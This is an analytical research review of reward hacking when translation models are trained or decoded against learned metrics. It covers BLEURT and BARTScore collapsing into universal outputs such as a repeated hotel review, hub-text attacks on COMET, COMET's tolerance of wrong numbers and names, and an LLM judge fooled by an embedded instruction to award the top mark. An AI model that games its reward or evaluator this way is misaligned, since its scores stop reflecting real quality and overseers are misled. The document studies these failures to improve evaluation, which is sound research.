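The choice of both candidates now depends only on their BLEURT scores. The two chosen have the largest score difference, so a small error in BLEURT is less likely to reverse their order. The loss also takes less computation than minimum risk training, because each update needs the policy's scores for two candidates instead of all ten.

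Here is an example with three candidates, invented scores and $m = 0.1$, the value that generally worked for BLEURT:

| Candidate | BLEURT score $R$ | Policy's score $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| B | 0.50 | −0.48 |
| C | −0.10 | −0.45 |

1. BLEURT rates B highest and C lowest, so $y^{+}$ is B and $y^{-}$ is C.
2. The rewards differ by 0.60, so the policy should score B above C by at least 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.06.
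3. At present it scores B below C by 0.03, so the loss is 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09.
4. Training raises B and lowers C. If B reaches −0.44 and C falls to −0.51, B leads by 0.07 and the loss is zero.

Max-margin would have compared B with A and made A less likely, although A is a decent translation. The contrastive loss affects A only through side effects of changing shared parameters. The drawback is that the policy still ranks A first after step 4, so beam search would still return it. The output changes only if the preference for B-like over C-like wording, learned over many sentences, eventually makes a better candidate rank first.

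Both losses depend only on the difference between two scores, so a policy can also satisfy them by making both candidates less likely. Edunov and colleagues saw a similar problem when they added the human reference to the candidates: the model learned to give nearly everything a low probability, with the reference's slightly higher. Using the policy's own best candidate as the target reduces this risk. Edunov and colleagues also combined their losses with ordinary token-level training, and in that setup max-margin worked well and gave very similar results over five runs. The instability that Shu and colleagues saw may therefore depend as much on the setup as on the loss.

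### BLEURT rose and BLEU mostly fell

| Source language | BLEURT before | BLEURT after | Relative change | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.167 | 0.195 | +17% | 30.21 | 28.94 |
| Romanian | 0.069 | 0.077 | +12% | 34.11 | 34.17 |
| Russian | 0.086 | 0.155 | +80% | 34.20 | 33.07 |
| Japanese | 0.154 | 0.202 | +31% | 28.81 | 20.75 |

BLEURT rose by more than 10 percent for every language pair, while BLEU fell for all but Romanian. The percentages make the BLEURT gains look larger than they are, because this version of BLEURT has no natural zero point and even a small gain over a baseline near zero is a large percentage. Across all four language pairs, the scores of individual baseline translations had a standard deviation of 0.48. The 80 percent gain for Russian is about a seventh of that standard deviation, and the Romanian gain is less than a fiftieth.

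Training on smoothed BLEU raised BLEU by less than a point for every pair. One problem with this reward, according to Shu and colleagues, is that two candidates get the same score if they differ only in n-grams missing from the reference, so the policy learns nothing from comparing them. BLEURT gives nearly every candidate a different score, which made training smoother, but some of those differences are arbitrary. For the reference "Billy Donovan will be sixth coach of Zach LaVine", BLEURT gave 0.164 to "Donovan will be fifth coach of Zach Curry" and 0.008 to the same sentence with "Bryant" in place of "Curry". Both names are wrong, yet the scores differ by 0.156, more than twice the average gain for any language pair.

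The Japanese result looks the most alarming. BLEU fell by eight points, and the new translations differed from the baseline's by about 12 tokens per sentence, in a test set where sentences average about 26 words. These changes could reflect extensive paraphrasing or worse translations, and neither metric can distinguish between the two.

### What human raters found

Shu and colleagues hired crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare translations from German, Russian and Japanese. For each language and each pair of models, the workers judged 50 pairs of translations on adequacy, fluency and coverage (whether any meaning is missing). Three workers judged each pair without knowing which model produced which translation, and the majority decided. The table gives the first-named model's win and loss percentages, and the remaining pairs were ties.

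| Comparison | Adequacy | Fluency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT vs baseline, German | 21–19 | 17–20 | 23–12 |
| BLEURT vs baseline, Russian | 26–19 | 22–22 | 25–18 |
| BLEURT vs baseline, Japanese | 26–29 | 24–22 | 22–20 |
| BLEURT vs baseline, combined | 24–22 | 21–21 | 23–17 |
| Smoothed BLEU vs baseline, combined | 26–16 | 21–17 | 22–16 |
| BLEURT vs smoothed BLEU, combined | 27–23 | 23–23 | 25–22 |

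The BLEURT models beat the baseline in all three languages only on coverage, and for Japanese their lead is about one sentence. Across the three languages combined, they have roughly 34 wins and 26 losses. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

The comparison with smoothed BLEU also gives little reason to think that BLEURT was the better reward. On adequacy, the smoothed-BLEU models beat the baseline by ten percentage points and the BLEURT models beat it by only two. Yet the BLEURT models beat the smoothed-BLEU models in the direct comparison. One would expect such inconsistent results from small samples.

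Another problem is that the workers judged from much the same information as BLEURT. Shu and colleagues had trouble finding workers who spoke the source languages, so they asked workers to compare each translation with the reference. Checking the source was optional, and the workers spent an average of 57 seconds on a job. If the reference omits or distorts something, a worker who reads only the reference will make the same mistake as BLEURT.

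Even so, this evaluation would have caught a crude exploit. If the policy had learned to produce stock sentences, the workers would have seen that its output was unrelated to the references, and the BLEURT models would have lost by a wide margin. But even the Japanese translations were rated about equal to the baseline's, despite an eight-point drop in BLEU.

Shu and colleagues also read 40 translations themselves, ten per language pair. They sampled only from cases where BLEURT had risen by at least 0.3 and smoothed BLEU had fallen by at least 3 percent, where an exploit was most likely to show up. They judged 25 of the 40 better than the baseline, 10 about the same and 5 worse. Most of the improvements were words closer in meaning to the reference. In one, the reference had "recent scientific achievements" and the translation changed from "modern scientific breakthroughs" to "the latest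 scientific breakthroughs". Although the researchers were judging their own system, this is the most direct evidence that the large BLEURT gains mostly did not come from fooling the metric.

### How far the result generalizes

Better human ratings are available for a related method. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) used BLEURT for MBR decoding, choosing among 1,000 samples per sentence, and had professional translators mark the errors. For German to English, switching from beam search to MBR with the newer of two BLEURT versions lowered BLEU from 33.1 to 28.4, but it also lowered the error score from 0.345 to 0.272. They don't report the reduction in errors as statistically significant. For English to German, BLEU fell even further and the reduction in errors was significant. Translations can therefore improve even when BLEU drops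 by several points, so Shu and colleagues were right not to treat such a drop as proof of damage.

When Freitag and colleagues repeated the English–German test with a smaller model, similar in size to the ones Shu and colleagues trained, MBR decoding still raised BLEURT slightly, from 69.7 to 70.5, but the average rating from translators fell from 4.31 to 3.55 on a scale from 0 to 6. Selecting outputs isn't the same as training on them, but this result shows that BLEURT can rise while quality falls, even when the model isn't trained to raise it.

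BLEURT was also a fairly stable reward in other experiments on translation into English, although these relied on automatic metrics. Nakatani, Kajiwara and Ninomiya (2022), in *Comparing BERT-based Reward Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Machine Translation*, trained a German–English model with REINFORCE, giving ordinary likelihood training 30 percent of the weight. With BLEURT as the reward, all eight metrics they tracked improved, including BLEU, which rose from 33.73 to 33.85. The likelihood term may explain why BLEU didn't fall. Yan and colleagues used a later, multilingual BLEURT for minimum risk training from German, Chinese and Finnish into English. BLEU fell by 1 to 7 percent, but COMET rose for all three language pairs.

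These results, like those of Shu and colleagues, come from short runs. For translation into English, Yan and colleagues evaluated the model at its peak BLEURT score, which came after 100 to 550 steps. Shu and colleagues typically trained for one or two passes over the data. A longer run, or a stronger optimizer such as GRPO with a large language model, might lead to exploits that did not appear in these runs.

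Choosing a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) by its reward adds to the uncertainty. Shu and colleagues measured BLEURT on validation data every 20 steps and kept the checkpoint with the highest score. This protects against ordinary overfitting, which lowers the validation score, as they saw for Romanian after 2,000 steps, but not against overoptimization, where the score keeps rising while quality falls. If quality had peaked earlier, they would have discarded a better checkpoint, and human ratings of the final models alone couldn't reveal it. Human ratings of several checkpoints would have shown whether quality was still rising when training stopped.

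More recent work gives further reasons for caution about BLEURT. *GRRM* (2026) reports that it can miss critical errors in difficult translations. In *MO-GRPO* (2025), Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues used GRPO to train models to translate into Japanese, adding BLEURT to a readability score to form the reward. One model learned to maximize the readability score by writing no Japanese. BLEURT still gave one of its English outputs 0.57, compared with 0.69 for a Japanese translation from a model trained with the two rewards balanced.

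The most important limit is that Shu and colleagues tested only translation into English. When Yan and colleagues trained with the multilingual version of BLEURT as the reward for translating from English into German and Chinese, the translations collapsed.

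## Universal translations that BLEURT and BARTScore score highly

After fine-tuning on BLEURT, the English–German model translated more than a third of its test sentences as the same passage of hotel praise. Scores on every other metric in the experiment fell, most of them steeply, but BLEURT scored these outputs higher than the real translations the model had produced before. Yan and colleagues found such universal translations for BARTScore too. They found none for the remaining metrics, although their method could have missed some.

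### How the comparison worked

Yan and colleagues trained six "base"-size Transformers, one for each translation direction between English and German, Chinese or Finnish. After ordinary training on references, they fine-tuned each model by MRT on one metric at a time and tracked all the others. The six metrics were BLEU, BERTScore, BARTScore, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE. UniTE, like COMET, is a regression metric that builds on XLM-RoBERTa, and they tried it both with and without the source.

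This design assumes that training on a sound reward shouldn't ruin every other measure of quality. If the reward rises while all the other metrics plunge, the outputs probably exploit it, and reading a few of them is enough to check. Yan and colleagues point out that flaws shared by all the metrics would go unnoticed, and they report no human ratings that could have caught them.

For translation into English, Yan and colleagues computed BARTScore as the mean of precision and recall against the reference. For translation out of English, they used a multilingual BART and BARTScore's faithfulness form, which uses the source in place of a reference.

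### The results for English to German

For each run, Yan and colleagues compared the model at its highest reward score with the same model before MRT. The table gives the changes in percent and leaves out BLEU as a reward because it never rose above its starting value. The UniTE column is for the form that doesn't use the source, and scores from the other form changed almost identically.

| Reward | BLEU | BERTScore | BARTScore | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE |
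|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7 | +0.7 | −0.2 | +0.7 | +4.6 | +4.3 |
| BARTScore | −100.0 | −176.8 | +92.2 | −79.8 | −574.4 | −397.1 |
| BLEURT | −100.0 | −107.5 | −20.3 | +15.0 | −435.0 | −423.1 |
| COMET | −14.8 | −3.0 | −0.9 | +1.7 | +13.4 | +10.9 |
| UniTE, reference only | −31.7 | −11.5 | −3.1 | −0.4 | +2.7 | +19.1 |
| UniTE, source and reference | −39.1 | −15.3 | −4.2 | −2.4 | −4.3 | +22.0 |

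A positive score that falls by more than 100 percent ends up below zero. Yan and colleagues equate a COMET gain of about 14.5 percent with about 7 points, where 100 points equal 1.0, so the starting average was roughly 0.48. A fall of 435 percent from there gives 0.48 × (1 − 4.35) ≈ −1.6. BLEU can't go below zero, so it can fall by at most 100 percent, from 28.4 to 0.

BERTScore went negative as well. Raw BERTScores are almost never negative, so these scores were presumably rescaled so that random pairs of sentences average zero. If so, the BLEURT-trained model's outputs resembled their references slightly less than random sentences would.

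BARTScore is an average log-probability, so it is negative, with a maximum of zero. A rise of 92 percent means it moved 92 percent of the way to zero. If the average started at −1, for example, it ended at about −0.08. BART's typical probability for each token would then have risen from 0.37 to 0.92, which is higher than for any real translation.

The other rewards did much less damage. When BERTScore was the reward, it peaked after 100 steps and the scores hardly changed. Except with the source-based form of UniTE, training on either COMET or UniTE also raised the other's score, while BLEU fell by 15 to 32 percent. Yan and colleagues take the smooth curves of these metrics as a sign that they may be more robust. They are clearly more robust than BLEURT and BARTScore, but in the last row of the table, UniTE rose by 22 percent while BLEU fell by 39 percent and even COMET, which builds on the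 same pretrained model, fell by 4 percent. Whether that reflects heavy paraphrasing or early overoptimization can't be determined from these scores.

### The hotel review

The most frequent output of the BLEURT-trained model begins "Lage vom Hotel war grundsätzlich bestens", roughly "location of the hotel was basically excellent". It then describes the staff as largely obliging and, where necessary, helpful, before repeating both points. The German for "helpful" appears as "hilfehilfsbereit", a stuttered form that isn't a word.

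The model produced this text for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and a version that differs only in one capital letter for another 386. Together these make up 36 percent of the test set. Yan and colleagues measured the entropy of the outputs, which is highest when every output is different. For 3,003 different sentences it is $\log_2 3003 \approx 11.55$, which is their figure for the references. For the BLEURT-trained model it was 6.58, the same as if the model had used about 96 sentences equally often. If everything besides the two hotel texts had been unique, the entropy would have been about 8.3, so many of the remaining outputs must have been repeats too.

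Yan and colleagues paired the hotel text with three unrelated references to show that the score does not depend on the reference. BLEURT gave the text 0.87 against "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against an English sentence wishing the reader sunshine. None of these references is a German sentence, and a metric might give unusual scores for that reason alone. The 15 percent rise on the test set is better evidence, because the references there were ordinary German news sentences.

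Once a universal translation appears during minimum risk training (MRT), it can easily become the model's output for any source sentence. It earns a high reward for every source, so all the updates that involve it make the model more likely to produce that same text. Updates toward good translations reinforce each other less, because good translations differ from one source to the next.

### "Mallorca!" and the universal suffixes

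BARTScore's universal translations are cruder. After German-to-English training, the model's most frequent output was the word "Mallorca!" repeated over and over, which it produced for 141 test sentences. It produced a shorter string of the same word for another 137. BLEU had fallen by 99.7 percent.

Repetition raises BARTScore's precision because the score averages the log-probabilities of the output tokens given the reference. The first "Mallorca!" is improbable, but after a few repetitions BART assigns a probability close to 1 to each next token, so the improbable opening affects the average less as the string gets longer. Suppose the first token has a log-probability of −8 and each later token has −0.02. The average is (−8 − 0.2) / 11 ≈ −0.75 with ten later tokens and (−8 − 0.8) / 41 ≈ −0.21 with forty.

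Recall limits the gain because it measures the probability of the reference given the output, and a string of "Mallorca!" does little to make a news sentence more probable. If precision and recall start out equal, raising precision to zero, its maximum, improves their mean by at most half unless recall also improves. The gains were 39 percent for German to English and 37 percent for Chinese to English. For translation out of English, where the reward was faithfulness alone and had no recall term, the gains were between 83 and 92 percent.

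Yan and colleagues also trained a policy on recall alone. It learned to add universal suffixes, which are strings that can follow a correct translation without lowering the score. Like BERTScore's recall, this reward does not penalize padding, provided that BART can still recover the reference from the text before it.

### Testing the explanations

Yan and colleagues attribute BLEURT's high scores for universal translations to its training corpora, which contain many near-identical sentences. They attribute BARTScore's to generation-based scoring itself, which tends to favour text that is easy to generate.

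An exploit needs a policy that produces the text and a metric that overrates it, and the corpus explanation has to account for both. It convincingly explains why the policy produces the text, since the English–German corpus, from the 2014 WMT competition, contains many hotel reviews. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) give independent support in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*. They trained an ordinary German–English Transformer on a later WMT corpus, with no metric as a reward, and had professional translators check 3,415 suspicious outputs. For a source about opening the windows of a room and marvelling at the view, the model had written that the staff were very friendly and helpful, and for a complaint about ticket prices in Stockholm, it had described a hotel near the station.

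So a translation model can produce hotel reviews on its own, though very rarely. Guerreiro and colleagues also looked for the origin of 44 different outputs that were unrelated to their sources. Only four were exact copies of training sentences, but the others contained long stretches that were frequent in the training data. The text that BLEURT rewarded fits this pattern, since it reads like a review but is unlikely to be a copy of one. The nine reviews that Yan and colleagues print, in English, all mention a clean and comfortable room, which the universal translation doesn't. Its repetition and many qualifiers look more like the result of optimization that started from a familiar kind of sentence and changed it in whatever way raised the score.

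The explanation for BLEURT's high scores is much weaker. Yan and colleagues suggest that BLEURT tolerates such sentences because its own training data comes from translation corpora and its synthetic examples may amplify noise. But Sellam and colleagues made the synthetic pairs for the original BLEURT from Wikipedia, which is unlikely to contain many hotel reviews. The English–Chinese experiment is a bigger problem, because the model collapsed under BLEURT there too, even though its training data came from the Linguistic Data Consortium rather than the 2014 corpus. Yan and colleagues don't print that model's outputs, so any universal translation in Chinese may have been about something else. The hotel reviews probably determined which exploit the German model found, but they can't explain why BLEURT was exploitable.

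All the evidence for the corpus explanation is correlational. The universal translation resembles some training sentences, but Yan and colleagues do not report how many. They also did not run the obvious experiment, which is to remove the reviews, train again and see whether the collapse still happens or takes another form. They did prevent the collapse by adding a likelihood loss or a second metric, but that fix works whatever the cause is, so it does not show that the corpus is responsible.

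The explanation for BARTScore has a clear mechanism, and separate tests partly support it. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) scored one human text against another, damaged the first in various ways, and checked whether the score fell. When they added repetition, no variant of BARTScore penalized it, and neither did GPT-2 perplexity, which is also based on generation probability. They do not list BERTScore, BLEURT or COMET as failing this test. Unlike the evidence about hotel reviews, this test is an intervention, because only the repetition changed.

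However, He and colleagues also tested PRISM, another metric that scores text by its generation probability, and it isn't on the list either. Repetition may therefore work against only some generation-based metrics, depending on the underlying model. In another test, random strings of very common phrases got much better GPT-2 perplexity scores than real text. They saw no such problem in translation or summarization, where the metrics condition on a source or reference. Conditioning evidently helps against some kinds of predictable text, but it doesn't stop repetition from raising BARTScore.

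The suffixes appear because recall doesn't penalize extra text. Yan and colleagues cite them in support of their argument about easily generated sentences, but that argument doesn't apply here. Recall measures the probability of the reference, which the policy can't change, so how easily BART could generate the policy's output doesn't affect the score.

In one direction, Finnish to English, training on BARTScore did not lead to collapse. BARTScore rose by only 1.2 percent and BLEU fell by 8 percent, although the same form of the metric had produced "Mallorca!" from German. The metric presumably still had its weakness, so collapse must also depend on whether the policy happens to produce candidates that reveal it. Yan and colleagues report one result per setting, so it is hard to say how much of this was chance.

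### Why the direction of translation mattered

BLEURT's behaviour split along the direction of translation, with Finnish in between:

| Direction | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET | Steps to BLEURT's peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | +15.0% | −100.0% | −435.0% | 5,750 |
| English to Chinese | +29.0% | −96.8% | −349.4% | 3,500 |
| English to Finnish | +2.2% | −51.2% | −8.0% | 1,400 |
| German to English | +0.4% | −1.3% | +2.6% | 100 |
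| Chinese to English | +1.7% | −7.1% | +12.0% | 550 |
| Finnish to English | +0.3% | −3.7% | +1.0% | 250 |

The training corpus can't explain this. The German–English model trained on the same sentence pairs as the English–German one, including the hotel reviews, with the English side as its target. Yet its BLEURT score peaked after 100 steps with little changed.

Yan and colleagues report the asymmetry without explaining it. The most likely reason is that BLEURT is less reliable in languages other than English. If the multilingual version scores German text less accurately than English, it overrates more German sentences, and some of them may score well against any reference. Researchers could easily test this guess by translating the hotel text into English and checking whether BLEURT still gives it 0.83 or more against unrelated references.

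The models translating into English may also not have trained for long enough to find an exploit. The English–German run also looked harmless before it collapsed, with BLEURT, COMET and UniTE improving while BLEU and BERTScore slipped, much as they did from Chinese into English. But BLEURT had already peaked in the runs into English, so those policies would have had to find a universal translation by chance rather than by following the reward.

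The late peaks also show that choosing a checkpoint by its reward can fail badly. In the English–German run, most metrics had improved at the early checkpoints, but the checkpoint with the highest reward is the model that writes hotel reviews.

BARTScore's larger gains in translation out of English are weak evidence about the effect of language, because the metric was different for those directions. But BARTScore did not always fall when training on BLEURT damaged the translations. It fell by 20 percent in the English–German collapse but rose by 2.4 percent in the English–Chinese one, where someone tracking only BLEURT and BARTScore would have seen both rise as the translations got worse.

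### Later searches for universal texts

No one appears to have repeated the full comparison on newer metrics such as xCOMET or MetricX. In the closest later test, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2025), in *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*, looked for a universal translation on the 2022 version of COMET, the default in COMET's software. They searched for one directly instead of training a policy:

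1. They left COMET unchanged and adjusted the vector that stands for the output until it scored as highly as possible, on average, against the sources and references of the 2023 WMT test set.
2. A second model turned this vector back into text. They generated 1,024 versions and kept the one with the best average score.
3. They replaced the tokens of this text one at a time, trying all 250,000 in COMET's vocabulary at each position, until no replacement raised the average.

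They then used COMET, on a 100-point scale, to score the result on the 2024 test set, and compared it with translations by M2M100, a translation model with 418 million parameters.

| Output | English to Japanese | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Vector from step 1, no text | 91.1 | 97.1 |
| Text from step 2 | 61.3 | 46.6 |
| Text from step 3 | 79.1 | 67.8 |
| M2M100's translations | 71.4 | 66.0 |

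One fixed text scored higher than M2M100, a real translation system, in both directions, though the margin into German was narrow and M2M100 is weak by current standards. On the 2023 English–Japanese test set, the fixed text scored 83.1 and the best systems 87 to 88, even though Deguchi and colleagues had tuned the text on that set. It still outscored several systems entered in the competition, which matters because the organizers have used COMET to decide which systems go on to human evaluation.

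The text from step 2 reads like a normal sentence, but it scored far below M2M100. The successful Japanese text consists of fragments of Czech, Burmese, Thai and Japanese. A translation policy would almost never sample anything like it, so reinforcement learning could not reward it. This is consistent with the stability of an older COMET in the MRT runs. Deguchi and colleagues show that COMET has universal translations, but not that training would find them. BLEURT's hotel review is more worrying because a policy found it during training.

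The English–Japanese text scored between 60.7 and 63.4 on three other language pairs, below M2M100 each time. These middling scores are weak evidence of partial success, because *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) shows that COMET gives positive scores even to empty outputs.

Mu and Lim (2022), in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, found that a single full stop averages about 0.892 on BERTScore's default setting, more than any summarization system they compared it with, even though BERTScore's token matching should make it an unlikely target. Part of the reason is that raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range. In one of their examples, a good summary scores 0.856 and the full stop 0.885. The full stop would probably score lower than a good translation, which usually resembles its reference more closely than a summary does. A translation model is also very unlikely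 to produce a lone full stop as a candidate for a whole sentence. Either reason would explain why MRT never found this exploit, so its failure to do so doesn't show that BERTScore is robust.

Word-overlap metrics have a milder version of the problem. Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, used a single training sentence as the output for every input in a test set. On a video captioning dataset, "A man is playing" scored 30.6 BLEU, compared with 47.9 for the best system. They chose the sentence by its BLEU score on the test set. The videos also had up to 41 reference captions each, which gave a generic sentence many chances to match.

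The grammar-correction metric SOME combines three scores learned from human ratings, with weights of 0.55 for grammaticality, 0.43 for fluency and 0.02 for keeping the meaning. Only the meaning score depends on the input, so a fixed sentence can score highly whatever the input is. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2025), in *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction*, scored more than a million sentences and submitted the best one, "The weather is mild.", as the correction for every input. It got 1.013, while the best real system got 0.846. The same output came last or joint last on two other metrics, both of which reject corrections that differ too much from the input.

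Metrics that follow instructions can be exploited more directly. In tests by He and colleagues, UniEval, which asks a language model yes-or-no questions about a summary, gave an overall score of 0.905 to a text that merely asserted that it was a coherent, consistent and relevant summary. Summaries written by people scored 0.864. Goto and colleagues tried a similar attack on large language models acting as judges, and an output containing an instruction to give it the top mark came first in five of six tests.

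There is only indirect evidence on whether the newest translation metrics also reward universal translations. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) swapped the references of 6,902 translations for wrong ones and found that the average score on XCOMET-XXL, a large version of xCOMET, dropped from 0.88 to about 0.45. Ordinary translations therefore don't score highly against just any reference. But swapping references can't reveal universal translations like the hotel text, which take a search or a training run to find. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its own tests, which apply a fixed set of manipulations, and warns that a model optimized against a metric may discover new ones.

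## COMET and translations with wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found that COMET barely lowers a translation's score for a wrong year or a misspelled surname. They used COMET to choose among samples from an ordinary translation model, rather than training a policy, and examined the selected translations. This weakness matters more in practice than COMET's universal translation, which is a jumble that a policy would almost never sample.

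### What choosing among samples can reveal

Amrhein and Sennrich used MBR decoding with 100 samples per sentence. Samples are often worse than beam search output, so a set of 100 usually contains many kinds of mistakes. Mistakes that the metric penalizes heavily disappear from the output, while those it hardly penalizes appear about as often as they do in the samples. Reading the chosen translations therefore shows which errors the metric fails to penalize, including ones nobody suspected beforehand.

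MBR decoding finds errors that a model already makes, but it can miss exploits that only training would produce. It leaves the model unchanged, so an output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears in only about 1 percent of sets of 100 samples, however highly the metric scores it. Training can raise that probability. If each update that rewarded the output doubled its odds, ten updates would bring its probability to about 9 percent. The policy has to sample the output before training can reward it, but rewarding similar outputs first can make it more likely to appear. BLEURT's hotel review probably arose this way over thousands of steps.

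### Error rates under COMET and other methods

Amrhein and Sennrich trained a base-size Transformer for each direction between German and English, each on about 5.6 million sentence pairs. Their test sentences, about 1,000 per direction, came from the 2021 WMT competition and had at least two human translations each. They ran MBR decoding with two versions of COMET, a 2020 version trained on DA scores and a 2021 version trained on MQM scores. For comparison, they also ran it with BLEU and with chrF++, which counts shared runs of characters and words.

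The researchers read the outputs that COMET chose and noticed wrong numbers and names, even where most of the 100 samples had them right. In one headline, the Algerian president's name, Tebboune, became "Tebboene". They then counted mismatches automatically, comparing numbers with the source and people's names with a human translation. The table gives F1 scores in percent, where a higher score means fewer mismatches.

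| Output | Numbers, German to English | Numbers, English to German | Names, German to English | Names, English to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | 94.8 | 95.7 | 73.7 | 77.7 |
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with COMET (DA) | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET (MQM) | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |

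Even human translations score below 100, because the count treats some correct renderings as mismatches, such as "15:00" for "3 pm". Amrhein and Sennrich therefore checked the flagged numbers by hand. About 3 percent of all numbers were false alarms, whichever metric was used to choose the translations. Real errors made up 4.4 percent with BLEU, 4.6 percent with chrF++, 7.2 percent with the DA version of COMET and 16.6 percent with the MQM version.

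Part of the gap arises because MBR decoding compares samples with each other, which COMET was not built to do. When Amrhein and Sennrich instead chose the sample closest to the two human translations, the MQM version's F1 for numbers rose by about nine points in both directions, while the DA version's hardly changed. The DA version was level with BLEU into English, at about 91, but scored 89 to BLEU's 92 into German, so the case against it is clearer for German.

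Amrhein and Sennrich don't report how often a random sample contains a wrong number. Without that figure, we can't tell from the error rates whether COMET fails to penalise wrong numbers or rewards them, so the sensitivity test matters more.

### What one altered detail costs

They used only the DA version for this test. They changed one detail in a human translation and measured how far its average COMET score against the same 100 samples fell. For comparison, they made the same changes to random nouns. Each cell gives the average drop for German to English, then for English to German.

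| Change | In a number | In a name | In a noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| One character added | 0.047 / 0.024 | 0.054 / 0.053 | 0.255 / 0.160 |
| One character removed | 0.048 / 0.037 | 0.044 / 0.044 | 0.214 / 0.113 |
| One character replaced | 0.024 / 0.011 | 0.056 / 0.064 | 0.270 / 0.180 |
| Whole item replaced | 0.064 / 0.040 | 0.122 / 0.103 | 0.320 / 0.347 |

Every change lowers the COMET score, but a wrong digit lowers it less than a tenth as much as a misspelled noun. Some difference is natural, since a misspelled noun is no longer a word while a number with a wrong digit is still a number. That can't fully explain the gap, because misspelled names also lower the score only slightly. When Amrhein and Sennrich altered beam search outputs instead and scored them against the two human translations, all the drops grew, but the drop for a wrong digit was still at most a tenth of the drop for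 a misspelled noun.

One of their German sentences says that a man called Green left a band in 1970, three years after its founding. MBR decoding with chrF++ chose "Already three years after the foundation, Green left the band in 1970." With COMET it chose "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980." The second reads better and has the wrong year. Amrhein and Sennrich don't give scores for this sentence, but their averages show how easily this can happen:

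1. Replacing a digit lowers the score by 0.024 on average in this direction, so the correct year would have been worth about that much.
2. The scores of two human translations of the same sentence differ by 0.111 on average, sometimes in favour of one and sometimes of the other.
3. If these differences follow a normal distribution around zero, their standard deviation is about 0.139. A translation with one wrong digit then outscores a correct but differently worded one about 43 percent of the time.
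4. With a misspelled noun instead of a wrong digit, the figure is about 3 percent.

The distribution is an assumption, and real samples vary more than human translations do. This extra variation would probably make the wrong digit matter even less.

This also suggests that training with COMET as the reward wouldn't teach a policy to prefer wrong figures, since they still lower the score slightly. But differences in wording would dominate the reward, so training would do little to keep figures right as it changed the surrounding text. Amrhein and Sennrich didn't test this, and the stable runs of Yan and colleagues don't rule it out, because the metrics they tracked score whole sentences.

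### Retraining COMET on synthetic errors

One possible cause is that COMET saw too few such errors in training. To test this, Amrhein and Sennrich copied machine translations between German and English, in both directions, from COMET's training data and changed one number or name in each copy. They gave each altered copy the original's human rating minus a fixed penalty. The ratings were standardized, so a penalty of 0.8 means 0.8 standard deviations. They added about 61,000 of these synthetic examples to the 640,000 real ones and retrained COMET.

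Retraining with a penalty of 0.2 had almost no effect. With a penalty of 0.8, the drop in score for a replaced digit grew from 0.024 to 0.305 for translations into English and from 0.011 to 0.264 for translations into German. Several kinds of number and name error now lowered the score more than the matching noun error did, though a replaced digit still lowered it less. The retrained metric agreed with human rankings of systems as well as before, with an average correlation 0.006 higher, so such agreement is evidently a very poor guide to how a metric treats numbers.

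Actual outputs improved much less. MBR decoding with the retrained metric raised F1 for numbers from 90.3 to 92.7 in translations into English and from 89.1 to 90.2 in translations into German. F1 for names rose by one point into English and six into German. The retrained metric did better than chrF++ on numbers into English and better than BLEU on names into English, but worse in the other six comparisons with those two metrics. It scored well below beam search in every case.

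The retraining also seems to have made COMET worse at penalizing untranslated text, a weakness that is easier to exploit than the one it repaired. Amrhein and Sennrich don't discuss this side effect. Their test included a copy of the German source as a "translation" into English. Original COMET scored it 0.593 below the human translation, but the retrained version scored it only 0.306 below, about the same as for a single wrong digit. A copy of the source has every number and name right, so the synthetic examples may have trained the metric to give too much credit for that.

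The gap between nouns and the other two types was smallest when synthetic examples made up 10 percent of the training data. Adding more didn't help, and it left a smaller share of intact translations to contrast with the altered ones.

Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the cause is in XLM-RoBERTa, the pretrained model inside COMET. If its vectors for different numbers are nearly the same, a short round of further training may not separate them. They also suggest that human raters may not have penalized wrong numbers, a problem that synthetic examples would only partly correct.

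Later results on synthetic errors are mixed as well. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) is a test covering 68 kinds of translation error. *BLEU Meets COMET* (2023) reports that only two modified versions of COMET beat the original on the overall ACES score, and the better one used augmented training data. But *Remedy-R* (2025) notes that xCOMET gave empty translations an average score of 73.8 out of 100, even though its training data included synthetic examples of empty or hallucinated translations. MetricX-24 gave them −9.59, about the penalty for two major errors.

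### Why these errors are hard to notice

A reader can notice a collapse by glancing at a few outputs. But a translation with a wrong year is still fluent and on topic, so a reader who doesn't check it against the source has no reason to doubt it.

Average scores don't reveal the problem either. Suppose training introduces a wrong digit into 5 percent of the test sentences. In translations into English, one replaced digit lowers a sentence's COMET score by about 0.04, measured against human translations, so the average falls by 0.002. Yan and colleagues' English–German run raised COMET by about 0.06, roughly thirty times as much. BLEU is more sensitive and drops by about 5 points per affected sentence, but this lowers the average by only a quarter of a point. BLEU often falls further when a policy starts to paraphrase.

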